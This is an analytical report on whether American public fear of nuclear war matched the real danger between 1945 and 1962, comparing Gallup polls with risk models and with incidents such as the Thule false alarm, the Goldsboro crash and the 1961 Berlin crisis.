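# Did public fear of nuclear war track the actual danger?

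## How fear and danger can be measured

The United States dropped nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. Nine states held about 12,300 of them in 2025, according to Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*. Pollsters have asked Americans about the bomb since soon after the two attacks, so there is a record of public fear that covers some eighty years, but there is no comparable record of how likely a nuclear war was.

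It is hard to say whether people feared nuclear war too much, too little or at the wrong times. A weather forecaster can check forecasts of a 30% chance of rain by counting how many of those days were wet, but there have been no nuclear wars since 1945 to count. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a committee study requested by the US Congress, concluded that past cases are too rare to give much direct evidence about the probability.

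The long peace does not settle how great the danger was either. In *The psychological power of nuclear weapons*, the historian Wellerstein (2016) compares anyone who takes it as proof of safety to a chicken that trusts the farmer because he has fed it every day so far. Wellerstein also argues that worry about nuclear war helped to prevent one. If so, fear reduced the danger, and a frightening year may have ended peacefully partly because people who could prevent a war were afraid of one.

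Researchers can compare the fears people stated with the danger that historians and risk analysts later reconstruct from declassified records of crises, accidents and false alarms. Fear and danger can each be defined in several ways, and the result of the comparison depends a good deal on which definitions researchers choose.

### Measures of fear

The measure closest to a forecast is expectation, the share of people who tell pollsters that a world war or a nuclear war is likely within some period. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (1993) cites Gallup polls that asked Americans about the chance of a world war within ten years. At the end of 1983, 52% put the chance at 50% or higher. By 1989, 29% did.

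Measured fear depends heavily on how a question is worded. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) cites another Gallup result from 1983, in which roughly a quarter of the public called nuclear war within ten years very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. This result need not conflict with the first, which came from a question about world war that asked for a percentage instead of offering verbal categories. But the first result makes the public look more frightened. Questions about world war are a usable, though imperfect, substitute for questions about nuclear war, because between 63% and 79% of Americans in polls from 1946 onward thought any new major war would be nuclear.

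People's estimates of the chance of nuclear war can shift with the numbers mentioned in a survey. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, by the psychologist Plous, reports surveys of more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987 about the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Before asking for a best estimate, Plous asked some people whether the chance was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90% or 99%. A third group gave a best estimate without seeing a number first. Compared with this group, people who had seen the low number gave lower estimates, and those who had seen a high number gave higher ones. Neither familiarity with nuclear issues nor concern about them seemed to prevent the effect. It can therefore distort the level of stated fear, but should distort trends less if the pollster repeats the same question in the same words.

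Worry differs from expectation in that it concerns how often or how strongly the possibility of war troubles people. Pollsters can measure it only through what people will admit. For example, women sometimes report more nuclear anxiety than men, and Fiske suspects that this may partly reflect what each sex feels free to say. Therapists in the 1980s described patients with deep dread of the bomb, but people who choose a therapist known for peace activism don't represent the public well.

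Researchers usually measure salience, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind, with a question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s: "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group describes it in *Priority* as the most common way to find out the public's priorities. Because the question makes problems compete, fewer people may name nuclear war during a recession even if they fear it just as much.

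Protest can be measured through marches, petitions and donations. It demands more of people than answering a poll, so it seems a more serious signal of fear, but it also depends on whether people think protest works and on what they are protesting about. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Boyer, describes the alarm of the 1950s as largely about radioactive fallout from weapons tests. Fallout was a real and related hazard, but a government could have ended it without changing the chance of war.

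Films and books are weaker evidence still, because few people make them and many may watch or read them without changing their minds. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this with *The Day After*, a November 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack. Fiske reviewed dozens of studies of the film's effects and found that people thought about nuclear war more often afterwards, whether or not they had watched, which suggests that the surrounding publicity was the cause. The effect faded after several weeks. Viewers became gloomier about food, medical care and their own survival after an attack, but the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought nuclear war was. Powell's University of Chicago master's thesis likewise finds that the public thought nuclear war no more imminent after the heavy coverage of late 1983 than before it.

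Saving behaviour offers another check on poll answers, since people who expect a nuclear war have less reason to save. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who rated nuclear war as more likely were less likely to be saving. The link held after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. This is good evidence that the poll answers reflected real beliefs. Saving is less useful for tracking fear over time, because it also responds to interest rates, incomes and much else.

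Research on people's responses to nuclear weapons became sparser after the Cold War. Kause and colleagues screened 18,505 search results and found 256 suitable articles on responses since then, many of them one-off studies that did not build on one another. This makes a shift in public feeling during recent decades easier to miss.

### Measures of danger

Here, danger means the probability that someone uses nuclear weapons in war within a stated period, and severity means how much harm the war would do. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, treats likelihood and consequences as two components of the risk and regards both as highly uncertain. Likelihood and consequences can move in opposite directions. According to the National Academies' figures, the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by more than 80% from its Cold War peak. This reduces the size of the largest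 possible nuclear war but does not by itself make a war less likely.

Whether Americans grew more afraid of nuclear war depends on which survey question is used to measure fear. In the 1950s about 40% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, and by the early 1980s about 70% did. Over the same decades, on Fiske's reading of the surveys, people came to see war itself as somewhat less likely.

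The obvious way to estimate the danger of nuclear war is to count past cases, which gives one war in the 72 years to 2017, or a rate of 1 in 72 a year. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) explain in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* why that figure is of little use. The one case, the Second World War, began before nuclear weapons existed and ended with only one country holding them, so nobody could retaliate with them. The danger also changes from year to year with politics, and several incidents might have turned out worse than they did. And a large enough war would have left few people, perhaps none, to count it, so anyone able to look back is likely to find no such war on record, even if the danger was high.

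Their alternative starts from the decision to launch. A state's inclination is how strongly its leaders, or anyone else able to launch, want to use nuclear weapons at a given moment. Its threshold is how strong that wish must be before they act on it. War begins when the inclination crosses the threshold, but it is nearly always well below it.

Tension with another state raises inclination, and so does a false alarm. The threshold depends on the leaders' attitudes, the strength of the international norm against nuclear use, and the weapons available. Low-yield nuclear weapons may lower it, and accurate conventional missiles that can do the same job may raise it. A dovish president might have a high threshold and still face more danger than a hawkish predecessor if a foreign attack raises inclination far enough. Since no outsider knows either level exactly, Baum and colleagues represent each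 as a spread of possible values. The danger at any moment is the chance that the true inclination is above the true threshold.

They then separate two ways of getting there. In one, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but faces some other grave threat, such as a losing war or a severe crisis, and strikes first on purpose. In the other, a state wrongly believes that nuclear weapons are already on their way and fires what it takes to be a retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is the sum of the two:

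rate of war = (rate of grave threats × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that one leads to a launch)

Crises tend to raise all four terms, and because the terms are multiplied in pairs, the increases compound. If a crisis doubles both the rate of false beliefs and the chance that leaders act on one, the second half of the sum quadruples. A faulty warning computer is therefore much more dangerous in a tense month than in a quiet one.

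The two routes also differ in how visible they are to the public. People can follow a crisis in the newspapers, but they usually don't know about a false alarm when it happens, and have sometimes learned of one only years later, a delay called the disclosure lag in this report. Public fear could therefore closely track the danger from crises and entirely miss the danger from false alarms, because people lacked the information.

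Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they don't assign probabilities to them because experts disagree about how close they came. The Stanford professor Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimated the probability of nuclear use through a single route, a superpower crisis over Cuba, by breaking it into steps. Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have set off such a crisis, or 6% a year. One of the three did, which brings the rate of crises to about 2% a year. No record shows how likely such a crisis is to end in nuclear use, so Hellman drew on the views of people involved in 1962 and chose a range of 10% to 50%. Multiplying the 2% rate by this range puts the danger from this route at between 0.2% and 1% a year.

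Hellman's estimate rests on only three events, and Baum and colleagues note that with slightly different luck there might have been one, or five. The last step is a judgement. Hellman also left out every route to war that does not involve Cuba, so he regards the result as a lower bound. Readers can at least see where the guesswork enters his estimate, which they cannot do with a bare expert opinion or an indicator such as the Doomsday Clock.

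### Tracking and calibration

Public fear can match danger in two ways. It tracks danger if it rises and falls with it, whatever the absolute levels. It is calibrated if the probabilities people state match how often such events happen or, where none has happened, the best estimate of the odds. If the true yearly chance of war is 2% in dangerous years and 0.5% in calm ones, a public that puts it at 30% and 10% tracks the danger well but is badly calibrated. A public that answers 1% every year might be about right on average but would not track the danger at all.

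Comparing public fear with analysts' estimates of the danger requires both to cover the same period, and they seldom do. People give odds for a decade or a lifetime, while analysts work in years. Hellman insists on a yearly figure because a probability of war has no definite meaning without a period. A 0.1% chance per year, which sounds negligible, comes to about 10% over a century.

The conversion is short. In the early 1980s a sample of people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war within their lifetimes at one third, on average. Take a remaining lifetime of 40 years and a yearly chance, p, that stays constant. The chance of getting through one year without war is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through all forty is (1 − p)^40. The Pittsburgh answer therefore means that

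1 − (1 − p)^40 = 1/3

so (1 − p)^40 is two thirds, 1 − p is about 0.990, and p is about 1% a year. A Chicago sample gave odds of one half, which works out at about 1.7%. The table adds someone who told Gallup that a world war had an even chance of coming within ten years.

| Stated odds | Implied chance per year | Over 10 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third in a lifetime (Pittsburgh) | 1.0% | 10% | 33% |
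| One half in a lifetime (Chicago) | 1.7% | 16% | 50% |
| One half in ten years (Gallup respondent) | 6.7% | 50% | 94% |

This result depends on the assumption that the respondent has forty years left to live. A one-in-three chance implies about 0.7% a year for a respondent with sixty years left and about 2% for one with twenty. The calculation also treats the yearly chance as constant, which is a simplification because the danger depends heavily on crises.

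Even so, the bottom row looks odd. Someone who gives even odds of war in the next decade should think it close to certain over forty years, but the averages from Pittsburgh and Chicago were far lower. These were different people answering different questions, so the table doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. It does suggest that "fifty per cent" in a poll often means something like "it could well happen" rather than a calculated rate.

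The Pittsburgh answer is at the top of Hellman's range of 0.2% to 1%, and the Chicago answer is somewhat above it. Neither looks absurd, given everything Hellman left out. The ten-year answer is much harder to defend. Because the reconstruction is so loose, we can use it to test calibration only coarsely, distinguishing a public that is wrong by a factor of ten from one that is roughly right, but not much more. Tracking can be tested with less precise evidence, since we need to know only the direction in which danger moved.

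### High odds and little worry

The Pittsburgh and Chicago figures come from Fiske's review of more than 50 studies from 1945 to the mid-1980s, mostly surveys of American adults. Fiske sorted people's responses into beliefs, feelings and actions, which are fairly consistent with one another on most issues but were not on nuclear war.

People thought there was a sizeable chance of nuclear war, and most did not expect to survive it. They pictured total ruin, usually in abstract terms, and described wrecked buildings more than wounded people. Fiske points out that their answers together implied about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. A patient who heard those odds from a doctor would be badly upset. Yet the typical adult reported fear when an interviewer raised the subject and otherwise seldom thought about it. Fiske also writes that "Most people do nothing." Some 77% favoured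 a mutual freeze on American and Soviet nuclear arms, but hardly anyone wrote a letter, signed a petition or gave money.

Some psychiatrists at the time attributed this to denial or "psychic numbing", a deadening of feeling in response to something unbearable. Fiske is sceptical, and warns that alarmed researchers tend to assume everyone else is secretly alarmed too. Fiske instead explains it by salience, or how much people think about the issue, and political efficacy, the belief that one's actions can change what governments do. Antinuclear activists thought about the issue often and believed that citizens could prevent a war but not survive one. Survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, believed they could survive a war but not prevent one. They rated war as fairly likely but reported little worry about it. Most people thought they could do neither, and Fiske argues that if they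 were right, their calm was not irrational.

This explanation fits the evidence better than denial does because it also accounts for the minority who did act, but it is not proven. Finding dread that people keep from pollsters would take long interviews with a representative sample, and no study had yet combined the two. In any case, low worry or a lack of protests cannot show that people thought the danger was small.

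Fiske also found that beliefs about nuclear war had changed remarkably little over four decades, despite new weapons and large swings in world politics. Taken at face value, this suggests that fear did not track danger, which surely changed over that time. But the review pooled surveys that asked different questions, which can hide real changes in belief. Gallup's figure fell from 52% to 29% within six years, which shows that a repeated question could detect large changes. There are also signs of change from the early 1950s, when the average American put the chance of another world war at about even. That was higher than the odds people gave in the 1980s, when the arsenals were far larger.

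## 1945–1961: From Hiroshima to the Berlin crisis

Between 1950 and 1965, Gallup asked Americans 21 times whether they expected another world war within five years (Smith 2003, *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*). The share who said yes was 65% in October 1950 and 76% in March 1951. It had dropped to 19% by August 1959, then rose to 53% by September 1961. These swings are much larger than Fiske's account of steady beliefs would suggest.

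Gallup changed the wording of its question during this period. In most of the polls up to 1954, interviewers asked whether the United States would "find itself in another world war" within the next year, and then asked about the next five. Later they usually asked only whether the country was "likely to get into" a world war in the next five years. In April 1957 they first remarked that everybody hoped there would not be one. These differences could shift the answers by several points, since someone who has just said no to one year may find it easier to say yes to five. They cannot explain the long decline, because the figure also fell under the later wording, from 56% in October 1953 to 19% in August 1959.

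Someone who calls a world war likely within five years presumably gives it at least even odds, which works out to about 13% a year. That is more than ten times the top of Hellman's range for war arising from a crisis like the Cuban one. The 76% figure, however, is a share of people, not the probability of war.

The table sets five of the readings beside what the public could follow in the news and what it had no way of knowing.

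| Date | Expected a world war within five years | In the news | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1950 | 65% | Advance into North Korea | China's decision to send its army |
| March 1951 | 76% | War with China in Korea | Soviet pilots fighting American ones |
| December 1954 | 50% | Fighting in the Taiwan Strait | Military advice to use nuclear weapons if it grew worse |
| August 1959 | 19% | Talks on Berlin, plans for a Soviet visit | Commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons |
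| September 1961 | 53% | Berlin Wall, new Soviet nuclear tests | Plan for an American first strike |

### The American monopoly and Korea

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had the bomb, so only it could have started a nuclear war. Americans were fairly hopeful about their safety. Lyons, in *The Gallup Brain*, cites a poll taken two months after the Second World War ended, in which 53% thought the country could develop a way to protect itself from atomic bombs and 22% thought it could not.

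Baum and colleagues list two crises from these years among their incidents. President Truman later claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of northern Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no evidence that he issued one. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 and 1949, the United States sent B-29 bombers to England, a few fitted to carry nuclear weapons. The deployment looks more like a signal than preparation for war.

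The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The 65% reading from that October is surprisingly high, given that American-led troops were advancing and the war seemed to be going well. Then China sent in its army. In November Truman told reporters that the United States would consider using "every weapon that we have", including the atomic bomb. Gallup recorded its highest figure, 76%, the following March.

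In 1951, according to Baum and colleagues, the Joint Chiefs of Staff drafted an order authorising nuclear attacks on Manchuria if Chinese aircraft based there struck American forces in Korea. American B-29s also flew practice runs for nuclear attacks over North Korea. That April, after reports of a Communist military build-up in Manchuria, Truman let the Air Force take custody of nine nuclear bombs, which it sent to the Pacific island of Guam. Baum and colleagues write that the United States never deployed nuclear bombs for use in Korea, and this is consistent with the transfer if the bombs on Guam, some 2,000 miles from the front, were a reserve. Truman did not announce the transfer, and it came after the March poll, so it cannot have caused the peak in expectation.

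Americans also didn't know that the two nuclear powers were already fighting each other. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American aircraft over Korea in MiG-15 jets with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence heard them speaking Russian on the radio. Moscow denied taking part, and Washington kept quiet because it feared that Americans would demand a wider war. Disclosure might well have pushed expectation above 76%. It might also have made the war more dangerous, since a president under public pressure to retaliate would have had fewer ways to avoid escalation.

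The harm to Americans from a nuclear war would still have been limited by later standards. The Soviet Union is now estimated to have had about five nuclear weapons in 1950 and 25 in 1951, when the United States had roughly 300 and 440. The few Soviet bombers that could reach American cities could not have flown home. In January 1951 Gallup asked people how safe they would feel in their own community in an atomic war. Half said they would feel unsafe and 42% said they would feel safe. Fear was more common in large cities than in small towns. With so few Soviet weapons, people in small towns were probably right to feel safer. In the same survey, 67% said that in an all-out war with Russia the United States should drop the bomb first.

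During the Korean War, many people expected a world war, and the danger was real. Whether 76% was too high is harder to judge. American use of the bomb against China was a real possibility, but it would not necessarily have led to the world war that Gallup asked about.

### Less expectation, larger arsenals

Stalin died in March 1953, and the fighting in Korea stopped in July. Yet the share of Gallup respondents expecting a world war within five years rose from 46% in April to 56% in October. Gallup changed the question's wording between the two polls, so some of the rise may not be real. The Soviet test of a thermonuclear device in August may also have contributed.

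By contrast, the share of Americans who told Gallup they expected a world war within a year fell from 26% in July 1951 to 20% in December 1952, 17% in October 1953 and 11% around the New Year of 1955. At that point, half the public still expected one within five years. People seem to have begun expecting war to come later before they stopped expecting it at all.

Gallup's five-year question does not appear in Smith's table between December 1954 and April 1957, and two serious crises fell in between. In the first, Communist China was attacking islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which the United States supported. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had recommended in September 1954 that the United States use nuclear weapons if the attacks intensified. In March 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use small nuclear weapons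 as one would use a bullet. China offered talks in April. In the second crisis, in November 1956, the Soviet premier warned Britain, France and Israel of a possible third world war after they invaded Egypt.

The polling has a similar gap in 1958. The reading was 24% in April 1958 and 23% in May 1959, which makes public opinion look flat. Between those polls, the United States sent ships carrying nuclear weapons to Lebanon, and the Joint Chiefs drew up plans to defend Taiwan with nuclear strikes on China. Records show that Eisenhower considered such strikes, but only as a last resort. Expectation may have jumped that summer and fallen back before Gallup asked again. We can therefore use the polls to compare calm periods and long wars, but they are nearly useless for crises that lasted a few weeks.

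The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957, between two polls that asked about the likelihood of war. Soviet rockets could now in principle carry a bomb to America. According to American Heritage, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* both ran eight-column banner headlines. The share of Americans expecting war was 35% in April and 34% in November. The polls' wording differed slightly, but a large rise in fear should still have shown up. Americans could evidently be shocked by a Soviet success without thinking that war had become more likely.

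The harm a nuclear war could do grew quickly throughout this period. Hydrogen bombs, which the United States first tested in 1952, could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. The American stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 12,000 in 1959. Long-range missiles were about to cut the warning time for an attack from hours to minutes.

Armed forces responded to the shorter warning by keeping weapons ready to use. Crews kept the nuclear material for older American bombs in a separate capsule until they armed the weapon, but the new "sealed-pit" bombs had it built in. A 1958 Joint Chiefs paper, included in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), called for part of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the American nuclear bomber force, to be "fully armed and ready" at all times. The Joint Chiefs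 called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion negligible, and a briefer told Eisenhower that it approached zero.

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the design work on American nuclear weapons, were less confident. In a 1959 study, they put the chance of a spontaneous nuclear explosion at one in a hundred million, leaving out human error. But they treated safety as a matter of "playing percentages", because a weapon that was useful in an emergency could not be absolutely safe. They also raised the possibility that commanders would mistake an accident for the start of a war.

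In the later 1950s Eisenhower also gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach him in time. The public did not learn of this until the 1990s. The policy made it harder for the Soviet Union to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but it also meant that more people could start a nuclear war by misjudging a situation.

The fall in expectations of war may partly have followed a fall in danger. American soldiers were no longer fighting Chinese soldiers, so the most obvious route to a world war had closed. But the danger from false alarms was probably rising as both sides built faster weapons and complicated warning systems, and few people outside government could have known enough to notice.

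Even the visible danger was hardly at its lowest in 1959. In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had given the Western powers six months to settle the status of West Berlin, and the deadline ran out in May, the month of the 23% reading. He let it pass and agreed to visit the United States. The 19% low came in August, after he accepted the invitation, so its timing makes some sense. The rise to 31% in October is harder to explain, because it came just after a mostly friendly visit. The share with no opinion also jumped to 37% that month, and in December 66% thought a peaceful settlement with Russia was possible. Any single poll is therefore weak evidence.

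### War or fallout?

Boyer reports that in 1959, the year of the 19% reading, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. One of Boyer's two sources for the figures is a book on Americans' hopes and fears, so the 64% may come from a question about what people feared for the country, which would tend to draw more mentions of war than Gallup's question about the most important problem. But Gallup's respondents were also highly concerned with events abroad. In the summer of 1960, international affairs made up between 46% and 60% of the problems they named.

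People can think a war unlikely and still regard it as the worst thing that could happen to their country. If the chance of war had halved since 1951 while the number of people it would kill had grown tenfold, the expected loss of life would have been five times as large. By that measure, people could reasonably worry more about war even as they came to expect it less.

Many people also worried about fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear tests in the atmosphere were already producing and that wind and rain could carry a long way. An American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific, and Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site fell ill, one of them fatally. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bone, was turning up in wheat and milk. Scientists including the chemist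 Linus Pauling warned that fallout could cause leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage.

The main American protest group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), grew out of the campaign against these tests. It introduced itself in November 1957 with a large notice in the *New York Times*, in which it warned of a danger unlike any before. A later advertisement showed the child-care author Benjamin Spock looking anxiously at a small girl. In May 1960 thousands of people filled Madison Square Garden for a SANE rally, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations. The speakers called for an end to the arms race, a much broader demand than a test ban.

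Boyer reports that public opposition to nuclear testing weakened when relations with the Soviet Union grew tense and strengthened when they improved. By late 1959, when relations were fairly good, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt in testing. If people had opposed tests simply because they feared war, opposition should have risen with tension.

One explanation is that people were mainly afraid of fallout, and felt free to act on that fear when war seemed remote. The movement collapsed suddenly after the 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, which suggests that many of its supporters had joined because of fallout. Another explanation is that fear of war itself made people want stronger weapons, as the 67% who favoured dropping the bomb first in 1951 suggest. Either way, support for a test ban is a poor measure of how much people feared war, and may even have fallen as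 that fear rose.

Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) is harder to explain as a fallout movement. It started in early 1958, the year after Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb. It wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, a demand that a test ban could not have satisfied. Its supporters marched each Easter between London and the weapons research centre at Aldermaston, in crowds that grew from thousands in 1958 to tens of thousands by the early 1960s. They objected to fallout, but they also thought the bomb was immoral and feared that a war between the superpowers would destroy Britain.

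Films and novels mixed the fear of nuclear war with the fear of radiation. In *Them!*, a film about twelve-foot ants from an atomic test site in New Mexico, the hazard is radiation and there is no war. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) and its 1959 film adaptation are about a war, but the characters are Australians far from the fighting who wait for the fallout to reach them. Anyone alarmed by strontium-90 in milk could have found the story easy to believe.

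The Eisenhower administration discussed the film in cabinet in December 1959. Leo Hoegh, the director of civil defence, called it very harmful because it left people feeling hopeless and undermined efforts to prepare them for an attack. The State Department and the government's information agency worried that it might lead audiences to favour radical solutions such as banning the bomb. These reactions show that officials thought a film could change public opinion, but they are weaker evidence than a measured effect on viewers. Still, the number of science-fiction stories about nuclear war rose sharply from the mid-1950s to the early 1960s, so the popular interest began while fewer and fewer Americans expected a war.

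### The Thule false alarm

The share of people expecting war rose again in 1960, from 34% in May to 47% in July, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit meeting in Paris broke up. That autumn the United States switched on the first station of a new missile-detection radar system, at Thule in Greenland. The station began initial operation on 1 October, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, and four days later it gave a false warning of a missile attack.

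The cause was the rising moon. A radio pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and return. The Thule radars were built to find objects within about 3,000 miles, whose echoes come back in roughly three hundredths of a second. They sent pulses in quick succession, so an echo from the moon arrived long after newer pulses had gone out, and the equipment could register it as the echo of a newer pulse from something much closer.

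The station was also incomplete. The design included a second type of radar to track individual objects, partly to reduce false alarms. Budget limits had delayed it, and construction of Thule's first tracking radar began only that October. The Air Force did not declare the station ready for manual operation until 31 December.

Accounts of the next few minutes differ. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the warning indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, and notes that some sources describe calm checking while others describe panic. The most detailed official account is *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, a history that the Institute for Defense Analyses prepared for the Pentagon. It says that the system predicted no impact points for the supposed missiles, and that both SAC and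 the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which received the warning, treated it as false. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) also says that officers quickly understood the mistake.

Another reason to doubt the alarm was that Khrushchev was in New York, which the Soviet Union was unlikely to destroy with its own leader there. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-language newspaper in the United States, printed a story that the Canadian officer in charge at NORAD had asked where Khrushchev was. The story is good evidence that the alarm was public knowledge by the end of 1961, but weaker evidence of what the officer said.

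The public had heard a good deal about Thule. CBS re-created the incident on national television while Kennedy was president. In the broadcast, according to Time's *Television Actuals*, more than a hundred unknown objects crossed the screens and officers considered advising Washington to retaliate, before their commander decided it was not an attack. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* described a "frantic flap" across the continent and bombers waiting on runways. The history by Wainstein and colleagues, declassified in 1992, gives a much calmer account than the one viewers had seen three decades earlier.

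Secrecy therefore cannot explain any lack of public concern about this false alarm, and the declassified evidence has made the incident look less dangerous. Officers had good reasons to distrust a system that had been running for less than a week. Gallup's next reading, in March 1961, was 32%, well below the figure from the previous July. Too much else happened in between to rule out an effect from the Thule news, but there is no sign that it made Americans expect a war.

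### The Goldsboro accident

On the night of 23 January 1961, three days after Kennedy took office, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died. Newspapers reported the crash and the weapons on board. *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina* cites a banner headline in the *Greensboro Record* and the Air Force's assurance that there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

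Sandia's engineers examined the bombs and reported that February how close each had come to detonating. The National Security Archive published their report in 2014. The crew had left both weapons set to "safe", but when the aircraft broke up, it triggered steps that normally required a person to act.

As the first bomb fell away, cords attached to the aircraft pulled out its safety pins, which started a generator and part of the arming sequence. The bomb landed almost intact. An arming switch, still set to "safe", kept the sequence from going further.

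The second bomb was further from exploding than the first, even though it looked armed when it was found and the first looked safe. It fell without an open parachute, and its timer never activated the high-voltage battery needed for an explosion. The crash turned the indicator on its arming switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts inside, so the switch could not have completed the circuit.

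Later judgements of the accident disagree about how reassuring the switch on the first bomb was. It worked as designed, but the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and this accident showed that the shock of a crash could turn one to "armed". Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said a few years later that the country had escaped an explosion by the slightest margin of chance. In a 1969 memo quoted by KVPR (2013), Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The memo became public in 2013, 52 years after the crash.

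The public in 1961 therefore knew about the accident but not the one fact that would have made it frightening. The main danger it revealed was a nuclear explosion on American soil. Such an explosion could have led to war only if someone had mistaken it for a Soviet attack, as Sandia's engineers had feared in 1959. Nobody has good evidence of how likely that mistake was, though it would surely have been more likely later in the year.

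### Berlin, 1961

In June 1961 Khrushchev renewed the demand that American, British and French forces leave West Berlin. East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall on 13 August, and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests on 1 September. In May, soon after a failed American-backed invasion of Cuba, Gallup found that 44% of Americans expected a world war within five years. In September, 53% did.

Part of this alarm came from the government. Boyer describes how Kennedy went on television in May to urge a national shelter programme, as a show of resolve before meeting Khrushchev in Vienna. Kennedy gave an even more alarming speech as the Berlin crisis grew. Panicky requests for advice poured in, and officials distributed 35 million copies of a hastily written civil defence booklet. A leader who wants an opponent to believe he will risk war may also frighten his own citizens, so public fear in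 such a crisis isn't an independent estimate of the danger.

Around this time Gallup also asked whether fears about nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans. Lyons reports that about 30% described a general dread, 11% said it was hard to plan for the future, and 10% were pessimistic and unsure whether they would wake up alive each day. These answers suggest more distress than Fiske found in later surveys, although asking people about fear encourages them to report it.

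The danger was real but differed somewhat from what most Americans imagined. New intelligence showed that the American arsenal was much larger than the Soviet one, although many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The Joint Chiefs had concluded that conventional forces could not defend West Berlin, and White House and Pentagon officials worked out a plan to strike 1,077 targets and destroy the Soviet ability to retaliate. Baum and colleagues write that Kennedy considered a first strike in October 1961.

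Kennedy instead had a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, reveal in a speech how far ahead the United States was. On 30 October, shortly after the speech, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, the most powerful ever exploded. The details of the American first-strike plan reached the public only in 2001. The fact that the plan was considered does not show how close Kennedy came to ordering it. The public was right that the Berlin crisis had made nuclear war more likely, but it expected the Soviet Union, not the United States, to strike first.

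A second alarm from the radar system came late that autumn, while the crisis continued. Fryklund (1962) described it the following April in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the *Washington Star*. At five in the morning, lights at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska indicated that something had gone wrong with the radar stations in the Arctic. Officers knew that an enemy might destroy those stations first, and when they tried to call air defence headquarters in Colorado, the lines were dead.

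General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), ordered bombers on alert around the world to start their engines and move to the runways. The lines to the radar stations and the headquarters in Colorado came back after about four minutes, and all the sites were unharmed. Engineers later found that the supposedly separate backup lines all ran through one point, where the fault had occurred.

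The alarm deserves more weight than the one at Thule because it came during a crisis and led to action. Kennedy had ordered SAC to keep half its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, up from a goal of one third under Eisenhower, so a mistaken warning could set more weapons in motion. But several barriers to a mistaken attack remained. Officers had no intelligence of Soviet preparations and thought the Soviet Union would be destroyed if it attacked. Bombers that took off would have turned back without a further order, and Fryklund's sources expected to have at least two hours to check the alarm before anyone sent that order. Those sources were proud of how SAC had performed, so their account may be somewhat generous.

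The Pentagon kept the incident secret for about four months. It wanted to fix the fault before an enemy could exploit it, and feared that people would think the country had gone to the brink of war over an error. Gallup did not repeat its five-year question until April 1963, so there is no way to tell whether the story changed anyone's mind.

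## October 1962: The Cuban missile crisis

In the first days of June 1962, 37% of Americans told Gallup that there was much danger of a world war, and 52% said there was not much. According to Smith, the share seeing much danger on the same question had been 59% in July 1954 and 49% in the summer of 1961, so fear was falling. But the danger was about to rise, because in May Khrushchev had decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, an island 90 miles from Florida whose new revolutionary government had become a Soviet ally.

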